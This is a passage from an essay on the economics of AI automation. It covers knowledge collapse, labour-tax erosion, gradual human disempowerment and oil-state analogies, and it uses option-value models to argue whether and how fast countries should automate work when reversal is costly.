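While Battu's teams lose their own capacity, *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) considers knowledge that belongs to everyone. This shared knowledge is largely a by-product of people solving their own problems. A software engineer who tracks down a rare fault wants to get her own system working. If she posts the solution online, thousands of others benefit, but she gains almost nothing from posting it.

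In the model, good decisions need both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. AI gives advice about the particular case. Because the advice is good, people make less effort to learn, which is reasonable for each of them. But when they learn less, they contribute less to general knowledge, which goes out of date as the world changes. Eventually nobody has enough general knowledge to use the advice.

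Whether knowledge can collapse completely depends on how much people reduce their effort when learning becomes less rewarding. When very little general knowledge is left, halving it again cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. It also makes learning less rewarding, so people make less effort. Knowledge recovers if their effort falls by less than three-quarters and disappears if it falls by more. For a complete collapse to be possible, a 10 percent cut in the reward for learning would have to reduce effort by more than about a third where effort is already low.

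That is a very strong response, and *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured it. People also learn out of curiosity, or because an exam or an employer requires it, and good AI advice does not necessarily weaken either motive much. In the model, if effort responds less strongly, better AI still reduces shared knowledge but cannot eliminate it.

Some evidence supports the first step. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25 percent decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, and Acemoglu and colleagues say the evidence strongly suggests that AI is the cause. However, the decline does not show that programmers know less, because many of the missing questions may have been ones the site had already answered.

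Critics also dispute the assumption that AI does not produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves note that AI has helped scientists design new proteins. When they let AI generate knowledge in their model, some general knowledge remains even in the worst outcome. The rest of their argument still holds as long as AI is not a perfect substitute for human effort. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that each generation in the model is gone before the next arrives, and argues that letting generations overlap would change the results on stability. Older people could then pass on what they know directly. This would help less if firms stopped hiring the young people who would learn from them.

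The remedy is more drastic than in Battu's model. A team whose capacity has collapsed can pay for its own retraining and keep the benefit, but relearning general knowledge mostly benefits other people, so too few would do it by choice. According to the MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, the analysis calls for a temporary moratorium on AI that gives this kind of advice until shared knowledge is back above the tipping point, and then a permanent limit on the AI's accuracy. Getting better at collecting and sharing what people learn is a gentler measure that always helps in the paper's model.

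### Whether the loss would matter

Many skills can be lost without harm, and few people miss doing long division by hand. In a Swedish trial that Sánchez describes, AI support for breast screening raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading scans by 44 percent. Even if the doctors became worse at reading scans without AI, their patients could still be better off.

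This objection is strong for skills that people would need only if they gave up AI, but weak for skills they need to use it. Sánchez also describes a trial in which some of the AI's advice was wrong and misled even doctors who had been trained to use AI critically. As long as AI makes mistakes that matter, somebody has to be able to spot them, and the AI users in Shen and Tamkin's study lacked that skill most. If AI stopped making such mistakes, a country would need the skill less and would also have less reason to reverse the automation.

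AI might also teach the skills it displaces. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better in the colonoscopies they later performed. With so few doctors, the difference could easily come from the individual doctors rather than their training. Pedersen and colleagues also expected AI to leave a lasting improvement but did not find one. So far, the evidence that people can learn while using AI is stronger than the evidence that they usually do.

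An AI tutor would be most valuable to a profession that had lost its human teachers, since it could pass on knowledge that no living person had. How much it helped would depend on why the country wanted people to do the work again. An AI that had become too expensive for everyday work could still train the people who would replace it, but if people had stopped trusting its judgement, they would be unlikely to want it to train new auditors.

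Relearning is often faster than learning. In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus reported that he could relearn lists of nonsense syllables faster than he had first learned them, even a month later when he could barely recall them. If professional skills work the same way, an accountant who had not closed a set of books for ten years might need only a refresher course. Battu assumes nearly the opposite, that people with less capacity left gain less from each hour of practice. Both could be true, since one person may relearn quickly while an organisation that has lost its mentors and routines does not.

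But faster relearning helps only people who once learned the skill. It would make automation easier to reverse in the first few years, while most former accountants were still of working age. As they retired, a growing share of the people a firm could hire would be learning the work for the first time.

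## How institutions built on paid work could change for good

A government that wanted to rebuild a lost profession would have to pay for the training, and most rich countries raise more revenue from taxing work than from anything else. Taxes on labour, including social contributions, made up 51.5 percent of tax revenue in the European Union in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Annual Report on Taxation 2026* (2026). Korinek and Lockwood (2026) estimate in *The future of tax policy* that about three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour.

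Pensions, health insurance, trade unions and schools also rely on paid work, so they would have to change if most adults stopped earning wages.

### What depends on wages

Labour income is the main source of money for social protection in most countries, according to the OECD's *Financing of Social Protection* (2026). The OECD's 38 mostly rich member countries got on average 25.5 percent of their tax revenue from social contributions and 23.7 percent from personal income tax in 2023 (OECD, *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024*, 2025). People also pay income tax on pensions, investments and self-employment, but employees' pay was the largest source of this tax in all 29 countries with data (OECD, 2025). Poorer countries depend less on wages because they raise over half of their tax revenue from taxes on goods and services.

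In many countries a person's own record of paid work also determines which benefits they can claim. An American usually needs about ten years of work to qualify for a Social Security pension, unless their spouse qualifies. A graduate who never found a job would therefore pay nothing into the system and earn no pension from it. Denmark, by contrast, collects almost no social contributions and pays for its welfare state out of general taxes. But income tax on employees' pay still comes to 17.1 percent of GDP there, so the Danish state would also lose revenue if wages fell.

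Unions depend on paid work because their bargaining power comes mainly from being able to withhold it. In August 1983 more than 600,000 American telephone workers went on strike, but most callers could still get through because AT&T had automated its exchanges. The strikers still won a pay rise, partly because AT&T needed people to install and repair telephones. If AI took over most office work, electricians at data centres might gain similar leverage, but they would not necessarily use it to help accountants.

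Governments pay for education partly because they expect to earn the money back in tax. Suppose a degree costs the state $40,000 and raises a graduate's pay by $10,000 a year for forty years. At a tax rate of 30 percent, the state gets back $120,000. If AI cut the pay gain to $2,000 a year, it would get back only $24,000. Governments have other reasons to educate people, but the degree would be much harder to defend to a finance minister looking for savings.

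### A ten-point fall in the labour share

Suppose that income worth 10 percent of the EU's GDP moved from employees' pay to the owners of capital, and that GDP stayed the same. The Commission puts the average tax on employees' pay at 37.1 percent, including contributions, and the average tax on consumption at 16.5 percent. Suppose also that the average tax on capital income is 20 percent, which roughly fits the Commission's revenue figures. Workers spend 90 percent of their income after tax, and owners spend half of theirs. The effect on revenue, as a percentage of GDP, is then:

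| | If workers get the income | If owners get it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes on income, including contributions | 3.71 | 2.00 | −1.71 |
| Taxes on consumption | 0.93 | 0.66 | −0.27 |
| Total | 4.64 | 2.66 | −1.98 |

Total tax revenue falls from 39.4 percent of GDP to 37.4 percent. To make up the loss, GDP would have to grow by about 5 percent, or the government would have to raise the tax on capital income from 20 to about 24 percent, assuming owners don't respond by moving their profits abroad.

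Social insurance would lose more. Employees' pay is about 48 percent of GDP on these figures, so a pension scheme that relied entirely on payroll contributions would lose about a fifth of its income. The extra tax on capital would go to the treasury, and the scheme would receive none of it unless parliament voted to transfer it.

The loss also depends on whose pay falls. Well-paid office workers pay a large share of income tax, so replacing them would disproportionately reduce American federal revenue, according to RAND's *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*. RAND expects that higher corporate tax receipts would not make up for the loss.

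If AI also makes the economy grow faster, revenue could rise even as the labour share falls. John Iselin and Ryan Nunn at Yale estimate that rapid growth from AI would add up to $216 billion to federal revenue by 2030, as quoted in TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). The gain would be about twice as large if labour kept its 2026 share of income. Even $216 billion is small next to the budget deficit expected that year, which is $2.2 trillion according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026).

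The American think tank ITIF (2026) considers even this too gloomy. It expects most displaced workers to move into new occupations, as they did after earlier technological changes, and advises governments not to redesign taxes around a fall in labour income that may never come. Its case for leaving the tax system alone therefore depends on how likely displaced workers are to keep finding new occupations.

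Economists also disagree about whether capital is taxed less than labour. In the United States, the top federal income tax rate on wages is 37 percent, while companies pay 21 percent on profits and shareholders pay up to 23.8 percent on long-term gains, according to Harici's *US fiscal outlook unlikely to see major relief from AI boom*. On $100 of profit, a company pays $21. If a top-rate shareholder then sells and pays 23.8 percent on the remaining $79, the two taxes come to about $40, compared with $37 on $100 of wages. This fits the Cato Institute's (2026) view that the American tax code does not undertax capital. But retirement accounts and charities, which hold much of the capital, are exempt from the shareholder tax, and other shareholders can postpone it by not selling.

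### How lost income could become lost power

Raising a tax on capital from 20 to 24 percent is a modest reform by historical standards. The average OECD country raised its total tax revenue by 2.6 percent of GDP between 2010 and 2024, which is more than this example requires. The case for irreversibility is therefore mainly political, because people who lost their wages might also lose the power to get such a tax passed.

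*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the fullest version of this argument. People influence governments and markets openly, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because they are needed. A state needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so it has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. If AI supplied the labour and AI profits supplied the taxes, people would lose the influence that comes from being needed. Their open influence would weaken too, since they would have less money to spend and could not threaten to strike.

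Countries or companies that kept people in charge would fall behind those that did not, and the winners could use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of human influence could become "effectively irreversible", even if no AI tried to seize power.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI with oil. Some governments that get their income from oil neglect their citizens because they do not need to tax them. Drago and Laine expect that governments and companies that get their income from AI would likewise stop paying to educate people, employ them or support them when they are out of work, because doing so would earn them nothing extra. According to a summary of their essays, today's power structures could become "permanent and frozen".

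Both arguments describe a feedback loop. Suppose an insurance company replaces most of its claims handlers with AI. Its profits rise, while the handlers' union loses members and has less to give to the party it supports. The company then backs candidates who promise lower taxes on data centres. Once they win and cut those taxes, AI becomes cheaper and other insurers automate too. With each round, the owners have more money to spend on elections and the unions have less.

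In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), the political scientist Paul Pierson applied Arthur's reasoning about competing technologies to political institutions and explained why such loops may be stronger in politics than in markets. A group that wins power can use it to change the rules in its own favour, for example by making it harder to strike or to vote. Its opponents then become weaker and may stop resisting, so the country looks calm although power has become more unequal.

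Pierson also argued that politics is worse than markets at correcting mistakes. A company that sells a bad product loses customers to its competitors, but citizens cannot easily switch to a better constitution. Politicians rarely look beyond the next election, and many countries deliberately make their basic rules hard to change. Even Liebowitz and Margolis, who doubt that markets get stuck with mistakes, accept that political systems can.

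But rules that are hard to change also protect people who benefit from them. In an earlier book, *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), Pierson found that Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher cut social programmes much less than they had hoped, partly because the programmes had created large groups of voters who defended them. A secure income for workers displaced by AI could be similarly hard to take away if it were in place before they lost their leverage.

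### Whether states only look after people they need

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose power and illustrate this with history, but they have no direct evidence that it would happen. They acknowledge that nobody has ever seen a society that did not rely on human labour. *Why do we need social singularity? (2026)*, a critique of such scenarios, points out that these scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If AI stopped improving while it still needed many people to work alongside it, those people would keep some of their leverage.

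The political scientist Agustina Paglayan found in a 2022 study of Europe and Latin America that governments often expanded primary schooling after violent internal conflict, in order to teach children to obey. This complicates the claim by Kulveit and colleagues, who cite Paglayan, that states built public schools because they depended on their citizens. A government that no longer needed workers might still want obedient citizens, so it could keep the schools open while teaching very little that gave people power.

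Workers can be needed and still be treated badly. Landowners in the American South depended on Black farm workers in the 1890s, while Southern states were taking away Black men's right to vote. Workers' protection comes from being able to withhold their labour, and the Southern states used law and violence to stop Black workers from doing so.

Pensioners are the best evidence that people can keep political power without working. They vote in large numbers, and governments are reluctant to anger them. Public pensions in the EU cost 10.4 percent of GDP in 2019 and 10.7 percent in 2024. In the United States, CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) projects that Social Security spending will rise from 5.2 percent of GDP in 2025 to 5.9 percent in 2036.

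Displaced workers might not be able to copy pensioners. Most pensioners can say that they paid for their pensions while they worked, and today's workers support pensions partly because they expect to claim one. A 25-year-old who had never found an office job could rely on neither reason for support. If only a tenth of voters were in that position, the rest might refuse to support them. If more than half were, they could win elections on their own, and owners would have to prevent fair elections, move their wealth abroad or give in. The loop that Kulveit and colleagues describe therefore has to damage democracy before it becomes irreversible.

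### What oil did to democracy

Oil states are the closest thing to a test, because their governments can be funded by revenue that depends little on their citizens' work. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that their governments kept taxes low so that people demanded less of a say, and spent oil money on favours and security forces. He also suggested that people in these countries were less likely to move into the kinds of jobs that had made people elsewhere better educated and easier to organise.

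Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Comparing one country with another can mislead, since many oil states might have been dictatorships even without oil. They therefore followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and tested whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. Countries generally did not, and in many of the tests more reliance on resources went with more democracy.

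Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that treating the whole period as one hides a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Then many governments took over their oil industries, and after that, dictatorships with oil were less likely to become democracies. If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect depends on the government controlling the money. AI companies are mostly private, so a government would gain this kind of independence from its citizens only if it owned them or taxed them heavily.

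The oil evidence is mainly about dictatorships that lasted, and less about democracies that collapsed. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and remains one, although corporate tax, much of it on oil and gas, supplied 28.8 percent of its tax revenue in 2023. But personal income tax and social contributions supplied another 45.2 percent, so Norway still needs its workers, and its example doesn't show what happens when a state can do without them.

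The rich monarchies of the Persian Gulf are a closer comparison. They rely on foreign workers for most private-sector jobs, and on oil and gas for much of their income. Their citizens have little power to change the government, as Drago and Laine would expect. But these states have provided their citizens with free schools, health care and well-paid government jobs. A ruler may want to keep people content even without needing their labour. On this evidence, people would be more likely to lose their political influence than the state's support, and they might live comfortably for as long as the ruler chose to be generous.

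### Why elites gave people the vote

Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson explain in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) why such generosity is an unreliable substitute for power. They asked why the rich in nineteenth-century Europe let poorer people vote, knowing that the new voters would probably tax them. They argue that the rich feared revolution and could not remove the threat by promising money.

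Suppose the poor can threaten a revolution only in one year out of five, after a bad harvest or a lost war. In that year the rich promise to pay them 20 a year permanently, but then pay only in years when the poor threaten a revolution. The poor would therefore get 4 a year on average and have good reason to reject the promise. The right to vote is more credible because it lets them demand the money even in years when they can't threaten a revolution.

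Britain widened the vote in 1832 after serious unrest, and Acemoglu and Robinson found similar pressure behind later reforms in several countries. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck tested this idea for 1832 in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015) and found that places closer to the farm workers' riots of 1830 and 1831 were more likely to elect politicians who supported reform. But Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004) that many of the rich wanted a wider electorate anyway, because politicians would then have to compete by offering clean water and other public services instead of favours for a few.

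The revolution theory only partly supports Kulveit and colleagues. In that theory, the poor have power because they are numerous and can overthrow the government, whether or not anyone needs them to work. Automating office work would not take away that power, but automating police forces and armies might, since a government would no longer have to worry that its soldiers would refuse to fire on a crowd.

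The theory gives more reason to worry about promises. If the owners of AI offered to support displaced workers for life, the workers would have to consider whether the owners would keep paying once nobody could make them. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, the poor got another chance whenever a new crisis came. If workers lost their leverage permanently, they might have only one chance to secure a lasting settlement.

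### What governments could tax instead

A government can raise revenue without relying on wages. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) argues that the best replacement for taxes on labour is at first a tax on consumption, such as value-added tax (VAT), which businesses collect at each stage of production. It reaches people who live on wealth as well as those who live on wages. An investor who spends $1 million in a country with a 20 percent VAT gets goods worth about $833,000 before tax. She cannot avoid the tax by spending the money later, so it gives her no reason to save less. To keep the tax from falling hardest on the poor, the government in the paper's model pays everyone the same amount each year.

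Governments could also tax AI services, but Korinek and Lockwood would for now tax only what people buy for their own use. A tax on someone's private chatbot works like VAT, while taxing a hospital's computers would make treatment more expensive and discourage investment that makes the country richer.

They change this advice for a later stage, in which AI systems act on their own and use most of the economy's output to build more AI. People would consume only a small part of what the economy produced, so a tax on their consumption would raise too little. Governments would have to tax AI's capital directly, including compute. In a simple version of the model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent.

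Suppose AI capital worth 100 grows by 10 percent a year before tax. A government that took 10 a year would stop the capital from growing and collect 10 every year. If it instead took 4 percent of the capital each year, it would collect only 4 at first, but the capital would grow by 6 percent a year, and after sixteen years the tax would bring in more than 10 a year. People who cared less about the future would prefer a higher rate.

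Legislatures have built large new taxes before. VAT raised 0.7 percent of GDP in the average OECD country in 1965, 5.1 percent in 1990 and 6.8 percent in 2023. Much of this revenue replaced other taxes on goods, so total revenue from taxes on goods and services rose only from 9.4 to 10.4 percent of GDP. Taxes on companies also grew as a share of tax revenue, from an average of 12.3 percent in 2000 to 17.3 percent in 2023 across 135 countries and territories, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026).

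Some of the newer proposed taxes would be harder to collect. A tax on windfall profits takes only what a company earns beyond what it needed to justify its investment, so in theory it doesn't discourage investment. But the Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* warns that such profits would be hard to identify under today's tax system and that the revenue could be years away. It recommends taxing capital income in general more effectively.

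These replies show that a state could fund pensions and schools without relying on wages, but they do not address Kulveit and colleagues' doubt that people without economic power could make a government do so. Legislatures created VAT and the modern welfare state when most voters worked and many belonged to unions. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the best tax on autonomous AI, but someone would still need enough power to collect it.

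### Which reforms would have to come first

Some reforms can safely wait. For example, if labour's share of national income fell by a few percentage points, a parliament could raise the tax on capital in its next budget. Reforms have to come early if they take a long time to build, or if workers would need bargaining power to win them but not to keep them.

VAT belongs to the first group. It took decades to become a major tax, and the United States still has no national version. Korinek and Lockwood recommend strengthening consumption taxes now and learning to identify unusually high profits, so that governments have working systems before they need them.

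Extending pensions and health insurance to people without a work record is easier to do early, while few people lack one and covering them costs little. Once many people lack one, it would cost far more, and the workers still paying contributions might resist.

Shared ownership of AI is the clearest example of a reform that could last even if workers lost their bargaining power. Korinek and Lockwood suggest public investment funds that buy shares in AI companies, or schemes that give every citizen a stake. Buying early works like insurance, because the shares would gain most if profits grew at the expense of wages. It is not a guaranteed bargain, since share prices already reflect what investors expect AI to earn.

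A country that wanted an AI fund to replace wages would have to protect the payments as well as the savings, as Alaska's experience shows. Alaska's voters changed the state constitution in 1976 to put part of the state's oil income into a permanent fund, which has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The constitution protects the money in the fund but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half during a budget crisis, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision the next year. Alaskans could still vote the governor out. People who depended on an AI fund would need the same power, so rules that keep elections fair and limit political donations would have to come early too.

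Governments can prepare for a fall in the labour share without knowing whether it will happen. A parliament could pass a law now that raised the tax on capital by 0.4 percentage points for every point the labour share fell, which would roughly cover the loss in the EU example. If workers find new jobs, as ITIF predicts, the tax would never rise. If the labour share does fall, the tax would rise unless the owners of capital won a vote to stop it. Without such a law, they would only have to block a vote to raise the tax.

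## Deciding whether to automate when going back is costly

A parliament can pass a tax that rises only if the labour share falls. Automation is harder to make conditional, because employers have to decide before anyone knows how it will turn out. In the 1970s, economists studied a similar decision, whether to build on wild land that nobody could restore afterwards. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) showed that if people will know more later, keeping the choice open until then has a value, called option value, that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out.

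### One decision under three assumptions

Suppose a country is deciding whether to automate its accounting. Doing so would gain it $10 billion over the next few years. After that, there is a 60% chance that automation would gain it another $20 billion and a 40% chance that it would cost $40 billion, perhaps because AI made expensive errors that no one in the country still had the skill to find.

If the country can't undo the change, automating now is worth 10 + 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 40 = 6 on average. That is positive, so a simple cost-benefit study would recommend it. But if the truth will come out in a few years whatever the country does, it can wait and automate only if the news is good, which is worth 0.6 × 20 = 12 on average. Waiting gives up a gain of 10 but avoids an expected loss of 16. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the same rule for business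 investment, which is to go ahead only when delaying a project costs more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

Automating now can therefore be the better choice even when it can't be reversed. If the early gain were 17 instead of 10, automating now would be worth 13, which is more than waiting would be worth.

Economists define option value in different ways, which give different figures for this example. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, compare waiting for news with waiting without any. A country that got no news would never automate later, because it would lose 4 on average. Waiting without news is therefore worth 0, and the option value is 12 − 0 = 12. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* compares waiting for news with the best immediate choice, so the option value is 12 − 6 = 6. The country should wait under either definition.

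Now suppose the country could return to human accountants at a cost of c. Automating now would be worth 10 + 12 − 0.4c, which is better than waiting if c is below 25. If c were between 25 and 40, the country would still go back after bad news, because returning would cost less than the 40 it would otherwise lose, but it would have done better to wait.

The advice changes again if the country can learn the effects of automation only by automating. It then learns nothing by waiting, so waiting has no value and automating now is the better choice, even if it can't be reversed.

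| | Automate now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| The news comes anyway, and there is no way back | 6 | 12 |
| The news comes anyway, and going back costs 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Only automating brings news, and there is no way back | 6 | 0 |

### Waiting to learn or learning by doing

Two economic models of AI adoption lead to different advice, largely because they assume different things about learning. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, from *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to be harmful, which they call a disaster. The damage would be proportional to the technology's power, and some sectors that had switched could not switch back. People learn about the danger simply as time passes, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming.

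In their main illustration, there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. It would do damage worth between one and five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using AI would be unable to stop using it. The best plan takes about 40 years to bring AI to every sector if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points.

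Faster growth from a new technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, because the technology would also do more damage, and missing a few years of its benefits matters little next to an enormous future gain. This result depends on the damage being large. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

The delays are also long because the two technologies start out equally productive, so waiting sacrifices almost no output at first. With 0.6 points of extra growth, no sector switches for about 18 years under Acemoglu and Lensman's formula. If the new technology were 20 percent more productive from the start, the first sectors would switch after about three years, and the last would switch about eight years sooner than if the technologies started out equal. This second case is closer to today's AI in the jobs it already does more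 cheaply than people.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that harm can be discovered only if people use AI. His model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI. Any harm in the model would outweigh the benefits, so a government that discovered one would want to stop.

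Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 in each period and may do damage of 20. Without learning, a government should adopt it only if the chance of damage is below 50 percent. If the government can try AI everywhere for one period and then withdraw it, the trial is worthwhile as long as the chance of damage is below 67 percent. At 67 percent, the expected loss in the first period, 3.3, equals the expected gain from continuing if AI proves safe.

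Gans's advice is more mixed when adoption is irreversible. A government that would have adopted AI anyway should then hold some of it back, while one that is slightly too pessimistic to adopt should introduce a little in order to learn. In his June 2024 article *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, he recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause. Gans therefore agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman on some caution when adoption can't be reversed. He disagrees with them mainly about whether a country can learn without adopting.

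Fisher and Hanemann dealt with the same disagreement over land. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed, but biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without cutting the forest down. They added that when only development brings information, the policy depends on how much development is needed to get it.

In the accounting example, suppose that automating a tenth of the offices would reveal whether automation is harmful. The trial yields an initial gain of 1. If the news is good, the country automates the rest and gains 20. If it is bad, the country is stuck with a loss of 4 instead of 40. The trial is worth 1 + 12 − 1.6 = 11.4 on average, almost as much as learning the answer without automating any offices. But if the chance of discovering harm equals the share of offices automated, as in Gans's model, a small trial will probably miss the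 harm. The country's best choice is then to automate about 81 percent at once, which is worth only 6.6 on average.

Neither model fits automating office work very well, because some of the consequences appear only with both adoption and time. Automating twice as many accounting firms would not show any sooner how much their former staff remember after ten years. This favours starting with a few firms and watching them for a long time. But studying a few firms can't show what would happen to tax revenue or consumer spending if most firms automated. Gans makes a similar point about laboratory tests, which can miss how people's behaviour changes once a technology is widely used.

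### Staged deployment

A government can organise such trials by allowing AI into some workplaces and deciding about the rest later. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a similar procedure for new AI systems. The regulator either allows immediate release or requires a test on a limited number of users. After a test, it approves the system for everyone or orders its withdrawal.

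They prefer this to making developers pay for harm, because developers may be more optimistic than the regulator. A developer that underestimates the risk of harm also underestimates what it will pay, so it may release a system the regulator would have held back. The regulator could set a higher tax for optimists, but developers would then have a reason to pretend to be pessimists.

More than 50 financial regulators have adopted schemes for testing new products since Britain introduced one in 2015. AI companies sometimes limit a release themselves, as Anthropic did with its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. These tests are mostly designed to detect harms such as fraud or security flaws, which can appear within months. A test of automation would have to track workers and firms for years, and keep enough firms out of the trial for comparison. The main drawback is the delay for everyone outside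 the trial. It also has to remain possible to withdraw the automation, so firms in the trial might need to keep some of their staff.

Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that the government keep AI out of the sectors where it could do the most damage until the danger looks small, and let other sectors decide for themselves whether to use it. This requires only a rough ranking of sectors by potential damage, though every sector would have a reason to lobby for a different place in the ranking.

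Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that making firms liable for harm often works better than banning a technology beforehand. Liability suits an AI that gives a client bad tax advice much better than it suits the loss of a profession, because each of a thousand firms could correctly say that its own layoffs had made almost no difference.

### Temporary taxes on automation

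A tax can slow automation without the government having to choose which firms automate first. *Should Robots be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2017) calculates the best tax on robots in a model with routine and non-routine jobs. The tax is 7 percent in the first decade, 3 percent in the second, 1 percent in the third and zero after that. It raises the pay of routine workers relative to others, which makes it easier to support people who chose their occupation before they knew about robots and can't change it. Once they have retired, the tax is no longer needed, because young people can choose non-routine work.

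That last assumption gives young people a fallback. If AI took over non-routine work as well, they would have no safer occupation to choose, and there would be no reason in the model to expect the tax to end. The model also depends on the government keeping its word. Each later decade would bring a new group of routine workers who could no longer change occupation, and the government would be tempted to prolong the tax for their sake. If young people expected this, fewer would train for other work.

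In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) argue for a temporary tax on automation, even if the government does not care about inequality. Displaced workers earn least in the first few years, while they retrain or look for a job, and banks will not lend them enough to get through this period. Firms have no reason to consider this when they decide how fast to automate. In a model based on American data, the best tax starts at about 5 percent, rises to 7 percent over a decade and fades to roughly zero by year 25. With this tax, automation takes 22 years to get halfway instead of 16.

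Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80 percent of their consumption, while other workers lose 0.19 percent and new generations lose 0.08 percent. Overall welfare rises by 0.20 percent. The government could help the displaced workers just as much by giving them an average of about $20,000 each, but that would cost far more than the United States budgets for its similar program for workers displaced by trade.

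These taxes slow automation, but their designers did not intend them to keep it reversible. If automation proceeded at a steady rate, a country with Beraja and Zorzi's tax would have completed 27 percent of it after ten years, compared with 35 percent without the tax. More people would still be doing the work at that point, and policymakers would know more. The same jobs would eventually disappear unless the country used the extra time to change its policy.

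A tax meant to prevent irreversible damage could be much higher. Acemoglu and Lensman's slower-growth illustration includes a sector where a disaster would cost three times the sector's output and firms would bear two-thirds of that. The right tax on using AI there would start at about 36 percent of the sector's output and fall to 15 percent after 20 years without a disaster. These figures depend on guesses about the disaster, while Beraja and Zorzi based theirs partly on how American wages have changed since 1980.

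### Keeping people who can do the work

A government can also lower the cost of going back by paying for some people to keep doing work that AI could do. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes such spending as a premium for keeping flexibility while new information comes in. In the accounting example, if the cost of return is reduced to 15, the value of automating immediately is 16. If the alternative is to wait for news, which is worth 12, the country should pay up to 4 for the reduction. If news comes only from automating, and even a small trial would reveal nothing, the alternative is worth 6 and the country should pay up to 10. As with other insurance, the country would usually pay and never need it.

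To estimate the cost, suppose the government keeps a fifth of a country's 40,000 accountants, or 8,000 people, working without AI. An accountant costs $100,000 a year and AI does the same work for $30,000, so the extra cost is $560 million a year. About 200 people must join each year to replace those who retire, and training takes five years, so there are 1,000 trainees at any time. Each trainee does work worth $30,000 a year, earns $40,000 and costs $40,000 to teach. Firms therefore need a subsidy of $50,000 a year per trainee, or $50 million a year in total.

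The total is $610 million a year, or 22 percent of what the country would save by automating the whole profession. If it later wanted all 40,000 accountants back, training them would take about fifteen years with one pupil per teacher, or ten with two. Without the retained group, the country might have no teachers left after forty years. If a skill has a point of no return like the one in Battu's model, the group must also be large enough to stay above it.

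Paying only for apprenticeships would not be enough, even though almost all of the money goes on practice, because apprentices need experienced people to learn from, and those people need real work. The retained accountants should probably also work in complete teams, so that they preserve more than individual skills. A firm that kept such a team would have higher costs than its rivals, so the government would have to pay for these teams or require every firm to keep one. The payments would have to continue for as long as the country wanted the option of going back, unlike the temporary support that could restart hiring in the reverse-big-push model.

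A cheaper measure is to have people who normally use AI work without it on some days. This may not be enough to maintain their skills. The Polish doctors whose detection rate fell were still doing some colonoscopies without AI, although AI may not have caused the decline. Practising without AI can also harm patients. If AI helps as much as it did in the Swedish breast-screening trial, doctors who screen 10,000 women without it will miss about 14 cancers that they would have found with it. They could avoid most of these misses by reading each scan themselves before the AI checks it, but that would save much less of their time.

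A country can also prepare for a bad outcome by reducing the harm it would do. If better checks on AI and support for displaced workers cut the possible loss in the accounting example from 40 to below 25, automating now would be better than waiting, even if it could not be reversed. Gans notes that research on a harmful technology can have the same effect by improving it until it is worth keeping despite the harm. The people harmed would still be worse off if they got none of the benefit.

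### What delay can cost

Waiting can also be irreversible. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where a government that waits for better science avoids wasting money on the wrong measures but lets the planet warm in the meantime. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that delay can also remove the chance to take a similar action later.

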